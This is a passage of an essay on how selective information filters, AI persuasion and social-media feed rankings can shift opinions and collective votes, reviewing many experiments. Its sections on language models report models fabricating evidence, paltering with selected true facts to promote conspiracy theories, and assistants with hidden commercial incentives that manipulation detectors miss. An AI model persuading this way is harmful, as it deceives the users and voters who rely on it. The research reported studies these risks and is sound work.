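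Competition can reduce some of the harm. Grossman thought disclosure was most obviously reliable where new sellers could enter freely, because those with good products would speak up to distinguish themselves. Opponents of the flood barrier would likewise want to publicise the three unfavourable studies. How much this helps depends on whether they can reach residents without going through the same filter.

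### How language models persuade

This theory does not establish how AI assistants persuade in practice, or how much they rely on well-chosen facts rather than invented ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based an experiment directly on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. One language model tried to persuade another of a claim taken from collections of human arguments, and the researchers measured how far the second model moved on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, moved the other toward support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The most common tactics were citing evidence, appealing to credibility and stressing consequences.

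The main weakness is that the audience consisted of language models. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and generally found the receiving model's changes of position reasonable, but nobody measured whether any human's beliefs changed. The effect also varied widely with the receiver, and a different model moved by 1.48 points after a single message. Cheng and You measured how far the receiver moved and how varied the messages were, but not whether the messages were accurate, so their results don't show whether the messages persuaded through selected truths or invented claims.

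Much better evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue, then rate their agreement with a stated position from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with those of a control group. The models were told to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

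The same team then used a language model, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims. About 81% were accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

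This could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that a model making more and more factual claims starts to run out of true ones. The evidence favours the second explanation. Across the experiment, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also instructed one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than when they asked for facts. That test was fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

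Later experiments make the quantity of claims look even more important. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length at human typing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was about as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten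 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of choosing which facts to present. The researchers told the models to argue for one side, so the accurate claims were presumably one-sided too, but nobody compared them with a balanced selection of equally accurate claims. The results show that a model can persuade with mostly true material and that falsehoods add little, but not how much less persuasive the model would have been if it had also mentioned the other side's facts.

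*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing selective truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. The first of these removed its safeguards, the second used its standard form, and the third instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker rated the claims.

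| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only the truth | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be truthful cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected its power to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead: the model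 picked out suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

Making up evidence therefore seems to matter more for conspiracy theories than it did in the political experiments. The likely reason is that a truthful advocate had few facts to support these theories, 91% of which the fact-checker rated false, whereas each side of most political questions has plenty of true facts to choose from. If so, selecting true facts should be more effective on the questions communities usually vote on than it was on chemtrails. But even for conspiracy theories, making up more evidence did not clearly raise belief more. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, and Grok 4 raised it by 21 points with 82% false. Another of the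 four, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people who talked to it.

Software that scans conversations for manipulative language may miss the ones that most change people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the assistant had a hidden incentive, for example to promote a commercial product. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

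Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that it had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A selective answer is harder to correct, because someone would first have to find out what it left out.

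## From individual opinions to a collective decision

A filter that changes some people's minds changes the outcome of a vote only if enough of them shift in the same direction to overcome the lead the winner would otherwise have had. Premise 3 depends on this condition, part of which is simple arithmetic.

### How many voters have to move

Let r be the share of voters that a filter reaches, s the net share of those people who switch to the trailing side, and m the leader's margin as a share of all votes. Each switch takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, which closes the gap by two. The result therefore flips when

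r × s > m/2

In an electorate of a million that splits 51 to 49, the lead is 20,000 votes, and slightly more than 10,000 switches overturn it. If the filter reaches 40% of voters, it must switch about 2.5% of them. If it can only keep the leader's supporters at home, each abstention closes the gap by one vote instead of two. The condition is then r × s > m, where r is the share of voters reached, s is the share of those voters whose behavior changes, and m is the lead as a share of the electorate. Here s must exceed about 5%. Zittrain's selective reminder also changes the gap by one vote per person, since it adds votes on one side and takes none from the other.

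| Leader's margin | Filter reaches 10% of voters | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points (50.1 to 49.9) | 1% must switch | 0.25% | 0.125% |
| 2 points (51 to 49) | 10% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 10 points (55 to 45) | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

These are percentages of everyone reached, but about half of those people already support the trailing side. In the 51 to 49 example, the filter therefore has to convert about 4.9% of the leader's supporters whom it reaches, or keep 9.8% of them at home. In Florida in 2000, 269 of the leader's voters switching sides would have been enough to change the result. So premise 3 is easy to satisfy in a very close contest and nearly impossible to satisfy in a lopsided one.

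In the formula, s is a net share of votes changed, so a filter that wins over 6% of the people it reaches and repels 4% has an s of 2%. The 10.6-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found for a fact-heavy chatbot can't be used as s, because it is an average movement on a 100-point scale, and somebody who goes from 20 to 30 still votes the same way. Experiments on real feeds, such as X's, are a better guide to the size of s than laboratory conversations.

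The formula leaves out several other things. Rival campaigns read the polls and respond, and an effect may fade before polling day. Where people vote by district, 10,000 switches spread over safe seats may not change who wins any of them. Many voters also can't be moved. If nine in ten of the people reached have made up their minds, switching 2.5% of the whole group means switching a quarter of those who are still undecided. *Troll Farms* (2024) models a government that uses a troll farm to sway voters who also have independent information. Committed voters need a stronger signal to change their vote than nearly indifferent ones do. The troll farm raises the government's vote share whatever the truth is, but the election can still produce the right result if the independent information is very good and opinion is polarised.

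### Why a shared source weakens a majority

A theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, suggests that a large electorate can decide correctly even if individual voters are often wrong. The theorem assumes that one of two options is objectively better and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

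Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the smallest case. Three jurors are each right 60% of the time. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%, and all three are right with probability 21.6%. The total is 64.8%, already better than one juror, and with 25 jurors it reaches 84.6%. For N voters, the general formula adds up every way of getting a majority:

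P(majority right) = sum over k > N/2 of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. With 1,001 voters who are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. On average about 551 of them choose correctly, and random variation rarely moves that total by more than 50. (The theorem needs a correct answer. A vote on the design of a flag may not have one, though Siscoe notes that "better" and "worse" are enough.)

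Independence is the assumption that a shared filter breaks, and a secret ballot does not restore it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence each other still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. Imagine that all 1,001 voters use one filter, whose selection is helpful on three questions out of four and misleading on the fourth. They are each right 60% of the time on the first kind of question and 40% on the second:

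Each voter: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%

Majority: 0.75 × (almost 1) + 0.25 × (almost 0) = about 75%

Each person is no worse informed on average than before, but the majority is now wrong a quarter of the time instead of almost never. Adding a million voters would not help, because they would all be misled on the same questions.

A filter can change a collective decision without reaching everyone. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review earlier work in which a single influential source limits a group's accuracy, however large the group. Suppose voters are right 55% of the time when they judge for themselves, but one in ten simply copies the source. Whenever the source is wrong, only 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of a large electorate votes correctly, so the majority is wrong too. The electorate is then right only as often as the source. If voters were right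 70% of the time by themselves, about 29% of them would have to copy the source to have the same effect. Three television networks could have had this effect as easily as an algorithm, because it depends on how few sources people share, not on whether those sources are opaque.

Discussion among voters can make the majority less accurate. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, a few leaders never change their minds, while the other voters repeatedly look at somebody at random and either copy that person or do the opposite. With three leaders who favour the right option, two who favour the wrong one, and voters who always copy, each voter ends up right 60% of the time. The model's formula then implies that the majority of a very large electorate is right about 69% of the time. If the same voters had listened only to the leaders, the majority would almost always have been right. In simulations, networks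 dominated by a few highly connected people gave less accurate majorities than networks in which people talked mostly to near neighbours. A feed that gives a few accounts most of the exposure plausibly resembles a network dominated by a few people, although real voters sometimes exchange reasons or evidence and voters in this model never do.

Deliberate slant adds a different problem, because slanted errors don't cancel out the way honest ones tend to. In *When Networks Mislead*, Lee and Hsiao (2025) simulated 1,000 voters, some of them partisans who exaggerated their candidate's merits to everyone they were connected to. Voters made their worst choices when one candidate was moderately better than the other. Putting independents in the best-connected positions limited the damage.

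### A platform that wants one result

The shared source discussed so far had no purpose, but *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) models one that does. The model combines Condorcet's theorem with Kamenica and Gentzkow's Bayesian persuasion. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman later published it in a journal as *How social media can undermine democracy* (2025).

Voters choose between options A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each voter has private information that is right 55% of the time. Without a platform, a large electorate would almost always choose correctly. The platform wants A to win whichever is better. It commits to a rule for sending each voter a separate message, either "A is better" or "B is better", and the voters know the rule. In practice, the message could be a true but unrepresentative article.

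Gradwohl and colleagues begin with an obvious rule. If A is better, everyone gets "A is better". If B is better, each voter has a 30% chance of getting "B is better" and a 70% chance of getting "A is better". After an "A" message, voters believe that A is better with these probabilities:

Private information favours A: 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 64%

Private information favours B: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55) = 54%

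Both are above one half, so everyone who gets an "A" message votes for A. When B is better, about 70% of the electorate still gets that message, so A wins every time. A single voter deciding alone under this rule would choose B in 30% of those cases.

A newspaper that followed the same rule would print one message for the whole town, so on 30% of the occasions when B was better, everybody would read that B was better and vote for it. The platform avoids this by drawing a new message for each voter, so the 30% of voters who are told that B is better are always a minority.

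Under the second rule, if A is better, the platform sends "A is better" 53% of the time and "B is better" 47%. If B is better, it sends "B is better" 57% of the time and "A is better" 43%, so it misleads people in favour of B more often than in favour of A.

| Private information favours | Message | Belief that A is better | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "A is better" | 60% | A |
| A | "B is better" | 50.2% | A |
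| B | "A is better" | 50.2% | A |
| B | "B is better" | 40% | B |

Only voters with two reasons to prefer B vote for it. They make up 21% of the electorate (0.45 × 0.47) when A is better and 31% (0.55 × 0.57) when B is better, so A wins by a wide margin in both cases.

A message is more persuasive when the platform sends it sparingly. To promote A, the platform needs "A is better" to be strong enough to win over people whose own information favours B, and "B is better" to be weak enough not to lose people who already lean towards A. It weakens the "B" message by sending it freely, so an auditor who counted the platform's misleading messages would wrongly conclude that it favoured B.

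The platform's power to change the result depends on how well informed voters are to begin with. If their private information is right up to two-thirds of the time, rules biased in either direction can work. Between two-thirds and about 70.7%, no rule biased towards A works, so the platform has to use an even-handed rule or one biased towards B. Above 70.7%, it can't change the result. This limit comes from the even-handed rule, under which the platform's messages are exactly as accurate as the voters' private information. People vote for B only if both the message and their own information favour it. If each is right with probability p, this happens with probability p² when B is better, and p² is below one half only when p is below about 0.707. If the platform also knew which option each voter's private information favoured, it could target only the voters whose information favoured B, and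 the limit would rise to 75%.

Gradwohl and colleagues assume that a platform with no competitors reaches every voter and knows which option is better. They also leave out conversation between voters, which matters a great deal under the first rule. The platform sends "B is better" only when that is true, so anyone who receives the message has proof. Nearly a third of the electorate would have this proof, but in the model none of them shares it. The second rule holds up better when two voters talk, but voters who pooled a few thousand messages would work out the truth under either rule. It is also unrealistic to assume that voters know the rule, though this makes the result more striking because the platform wins without keeping its method secret.

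### Who sees whose intentions

A filter can also influence a vote by choosing which other voters' intentions each person sees, without sending any message about the options. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* with 2,520 people recruited online. Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12. For four minutes, players could change their voting intentions while watching a small poll of other players' intentions. If a party finished with more than 60% of the vote, its members earned a payoff of 2 and the other party's members earned 0.5. If neither did, nobody earned anything. A party therefore needed at least 15 votes, including at least three from the other side, so players had to decide whether to hold out for their own party or settle for the smaller payoff.

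Every poll was accurate, and players knew that it covered only part of the group. In the baseline games each player saw three members of each party. Each side won about a quarter of the time and the rest ended in deadlock. The researchers then rearranged who saw whom, keeping the parties equal in size and letting every player appear in the same number of polls. The following arrangement meets those conditions with six people in each poll:

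| Players | What each one sees | Yellow's share of the poll |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 yellow players | 4 yellow, 2 purple | 67% |
| 6 purple players | 4 yellow, 2 purple | 67% |
| The other 6 purple players | 6 purple | 0% |

Across all the polls, yellow and purple players appear 72 times each. But half of purple's appearances are in the polls of six people who see only purple players and were going to vote purple anyway, while yellow's are spread out so that yellow leads in 18 of the 24 polls. Political parties draw electoral districts on the same principle, packing their opponents' voters into a few districts that the opponents win by huge margins. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, about half of players voted for the other party when their poll showed it winning. If three of the six purple players who see a yellow lead switch, yellow wins with 15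 votes.

Stewart and colleagues measure the advantage with a score for each player. If at least half of the people in a player's poll belong to her own party, her score is the share who do. Otherwise, it is the negative of the share who belong to the other party. The "influence gap" is one party's average score minus the other's. In the example, the average is 0.67 for yellow and 0.17 for purple, so the gap is 0.5, the same as in the experiment's gerrymandered games.

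| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party (yellow where neither was favoured) | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Polls that favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots placed to help one party | 53% | 18% |
| Bots placed to help both | 50% | 0% |

The bots were automated players that always backed their party. They gave it a modest gain in votes, but not a statistically clear gain in victories.

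The parties' incentives explain the deadlock in the third row. If yellow gains by surrounding its members with allies, purple's best reply is to do the same. Then nearly everyone sees their own side ahead and nobody has a reason to compromise, so most games end with no payoff for anyone. Stewart and colleagues compare the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma because neither party can safely stop first. A filter that gives all users more of their own side's views might therefore prevent a decision without changing the balance between the parties.

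Outside the laboratory, the researchers used records of who sponsored bills together and found significant influence gaps in six of eight European legislative chambers. They also found gaps in American political discussion online, favouring Republicans among blogs in 2004 and on Twitter in 2010, and Democrats in a network of news consumption in 2016. These gaps were about as large as those that shifted votes by more than ten points in the model and experiments. However, the data only describe connections, and nobody observed a vote changing because of the gaps.

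The effect is also probably larger in the game than in most elections. Players switched because they earned money by joining the likely winner and nothing from a deadlock. In an ordinary two-candidate election, somebody wins regardless, and a voter gains little by switching to the candidate she expects to win. The players had also been assigned to their parties only minutes earlier, and they had no information except the polls. The game is a better model of a legislature that needs a supermajority, or of voters who abandon a small party because they think it can't win. A feed could influence such voters by choosing whose political posts they see, though they could also look up a published opinion poll.

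### Mistaking a minority for a majority

People can misjudge what others think even if nobody has arranged their connections. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, trace this to the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do, because popular people are friends with many others. If popular people share an opinion, that opinion looks common.

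Suppose that only three residents in a town of 1,000 oppose a flood barrier, but everyone else follows those three and two neighbours who support the barrier. Each of them sees three opponents among the five people they follow, so opposition appears to be 60% when it is 0.3%. Even a chronological feed would give this impression. An algorithmic feed might strengthen it if posts by popular accounts attract the most reactions and fill the top of the screen.

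Lerman and colleagues measured how strong the illusion can get in artificial networks of 10,000 people. When only 5% of people held an attribute, 60% to 80% could see it in most of their connections, provided that some people had far more connections than others and the best-connected people held the attribute. In a real network of links between political blogs, an attribute held by 20% could look like a majority to 60% or 70%. The illusion was strongest where well-connected people were linked mainly to poorly connected ones, as celebrities are to their followers. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) also relates the underlying bias to uneven numbers of connections, which are common in real social networks.

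A false impression of what most people think can then become true as people act on it. In the standard threshold model, each person adopts a behaviour once more than a certain share of her connections have adopted it. If the residents of the town change sides whenever most of the people they see oppose the barrier, the whole town opposes it after one round. If the three opponents had been ordinary residents with few followers, their opinion would not have spread, even though the number of opponents and the opinions expressed at the start would have been the same.

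The evidence for the first half of this process is better than for the second. Lerman and colleagues used real patterns of connection, but they chose to assign the attribute to well-connected people, so their figures show how large the illusion can get rather than how large it usually is. They suggest, but did not test, that it may help explain sudden changes of opinion on gay marriage. The threshold rule also fits some decisions better than others. A voter can ignore what her friends seem to think when she is in a polling booth, but she is more likely to follow them when deciding whether to speak at a public meeting or have a vaccination that few of them seem to have had.

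A platform could also remove the illusion. *Eliminating Majority Illusion is Easy* (Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a two-party network in which every voter sees the minority party ahead. Adding three connections and removing three others corrects what every voter sees. The paper also proves that a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of changes for any network. To use the method, a platform would need to know which side each user was on, and with that knowledge it could also choose connections that created the illusion.

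## What experiments on social media feeds have found

The formula for overturning a vote depends on the share of people who act differently because of what a filter showed them, which only experiments can measure. Researchers have been trying to measure such effects on real feeds since 2010. They randomly assign users to groups, change what one group sees and compare the groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between large groups most likely comes from the change to the feed.

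### Reminders to vote

The experiment behind Zittrain's story took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that the experiment covered every adult American who opened Facebook that day. About 60 million of them saw a message at the top of the feed encouraging them to vote. It included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 people saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on users' own reports of voting.

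People who saw the message with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The message without faces made no measurable difference, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Each close friend who received the message also made a user about 0.22 points more likely to vote, and the average user had about ten close friends. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message itself brought out 60,000 extra voters and that influence between close friends added another 280,000.

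More than four-fifths of the 340,000 votes that Zittrain cited come from the estimate for friends, which is the less certain of the two. When the researchers simulated the experiment with no real effect, chance alone often produced figures of up to 0.17 points per friend, not far below the 0.22 they observed.

A repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election gave similar results. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found turnout of 74.08% among users assigned to the reminders and 73.91% among those assigned to none, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Once the researchers took account of who had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the reminders produced 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them from friends of users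 who received the reminders. They had expected reminders to have less effect in a presidential year, when campaigns are already urging everyone to vote.

Neither experiment tested the selective reminder that Zittrain imagined. Facebook sent the message to nearly everybody, so it presumably brought out voters on both sides, and the researchers measured turnout but not whom people voted for. But a selective reminder would rely on the same psychological effect, and Facebook would only have to choose who received it.

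Reminders may have a larger effect in elections that few people have heard of. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reports a laboratory test in which 267 people browsed a simulated Facebook feed containing reminders of a special election in their state. The number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131, compared with a rise from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size, though people who have heard of an election may still not vote in it.

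### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

Feeds mostly rank other people's posts, and Meta let a team of academics experiment with this ranking around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from late September to late December and left others on the usual algorithm. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

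A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm in the study was not Facebook's usual one. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud, which the original paper did not report. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after election day. That drop could account for part of the original paper's headline result that Facebook's algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

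If the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed contained 59. Undoing a 24% drop raises that to about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). By this rough estimate, Facebook's everyday algorithm would still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The correction is probably too large, because the election fell nearly halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

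The original paper had conceded that results might have been different with another ranking system. This general caveat answers only part of the objection, because it does not tell readers that the system had changed while the study was running. The critics continued the argument in an exchange with González-Bailón, who led one of the companion studies, and Lazer. Their *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the changes, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

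The finding on attitudes still supports the narrower claim that replacing the ranking Meta used that autumn with a chronological feed did not change people's politics. More recent evidence also makes it less likely that the emergency changes hid a large effect of untrustworthy posts. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes an experiment that cut such content by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. Their belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media and political attitudes did not change, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

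### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it. An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 also gave the algorithm to people who didn't have it, and its results were different. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers ran it without the company's help, since X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The surveys before and after were completed by 4,965 people.

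About three-quarters of the participants had been using X's default algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Of the chronological users, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed where they were. Of the algorithmic users, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The table shows their answers at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
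|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of top policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. That comparison had three times as many people, so a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to see.

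Some attitudes did not move in either direction. People who switched the algorithm on were no more likely to identify as Republicans and showed no more affective polarisation (coldness towards the other party). The change in views on issues seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

The result shows that a feed's ranking can, within two months, change what people think about a war and a criminal investigation. The researchers did not measure how anyone voted.

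### What X added and what it left out

To find out what had caused the shift, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. They then used a language model to classify more than 268,000 posts from each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
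| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This was by far the largest difference in the table, and it means the algorithm withheld many posts from outlets that users had chosen to follow. Conservative posts became about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. The algorithmic feed moved people in a conservative direction even though liberal posts remained nearly twice as common as conservative ones, in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

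Data from a few months earlier show the same pattern for individual accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 376 Twitter users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in chronological feeds belonged to news organisations, including the *New York Times*, CNN and Fox News. In the top ten for algorithmic feeds, commentators and meme accounts replaced all six. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones.

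Right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm than left-leaning ones did, but the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk replied to it or shared its posts. The algorithm may therefore have favoured agitating posts and accounts Musk engaged with, both of which were more common on the right. These are correlations from two weeks in February 2023, so they don't establish the cause. Before Musk bought the company, a much larger study by Twitter's own staff and outside academics had already found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, which is some evidence that his ownership doesn't explain the whole advantage.

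The lasting part of the effect probably comes from the accounts users chose to follow. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists, but no more likely to start following liberal ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's *chronological* feeds, which show only followed accounts, contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Somebody who tried the algorithm for two months and then went back to "Following" would therefore return to a different feed from the one she had left, because she would still be following accounts the algorithm had suggested.

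This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who had used it for years had already followed the accounts it recommended, and they kept following them after switching it off. The table of attitudes is also consistent with this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had newly switched to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along.

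That last comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of users differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not reweight for traits they had not measured. For example, people who turn off a default may want more control over what they read, and may also react differently when they lose it. The experiment also did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same users, which would have been the most direct test of whether the shift lasts.

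Another reason for caution is that the positive result comes from 1,206 people, and the analysis of their feeds from even fewer. The study also covered only one platform in one country over one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone, as Meta did. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) includes comments from independent experts, who thought the work was rigorous but warned against assuming the shift would go in the same direction elsewhere. One of them, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, interprets the shift as a by-product of ranking by engagement. If he is right, the same kind of algorithm could push users leftward in a country where the most engaging political accounts are on the left.

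### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two complete feeds changes many things at once, so Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About a tenth of all posts in participants' feeds were hostile before the experiment began.

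The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with no changes, one group spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down the feed, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91% compared with a control group. Another group had about eleven hostile posts a day added to their feeds that week, which raised their exposure by 23%. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

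Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings toward the opposing party by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats. Both estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so either result alone could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two together, because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

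The experiment also produced incidental evidence on whether users can tell that a system is selecting what they see. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X. Although participants knew they were in an experiment and had installed the software themselves, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made.

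A much larger project has since tried five different ways of improving feeds. In Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a similar extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in the United States for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants got either the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of these alternatives:

- posts and comments that show curiosity, compassion or reasoning move up
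- the same posts move up, and insults and outrage move down
- posts in which politicians or groups defy the stereotype of their party replace some political posts
- posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats replace some political posts
- extra news from credible outlets of varied politics appears in the feed

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Only two alternatives had a statistically clear effect on polarisation on their own. One raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, and the other added news. Most of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance did not change, including knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side, well-being and support for political violence. Participants reported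 slightly worse experiences on the platforms, though they spent a little more time on X.

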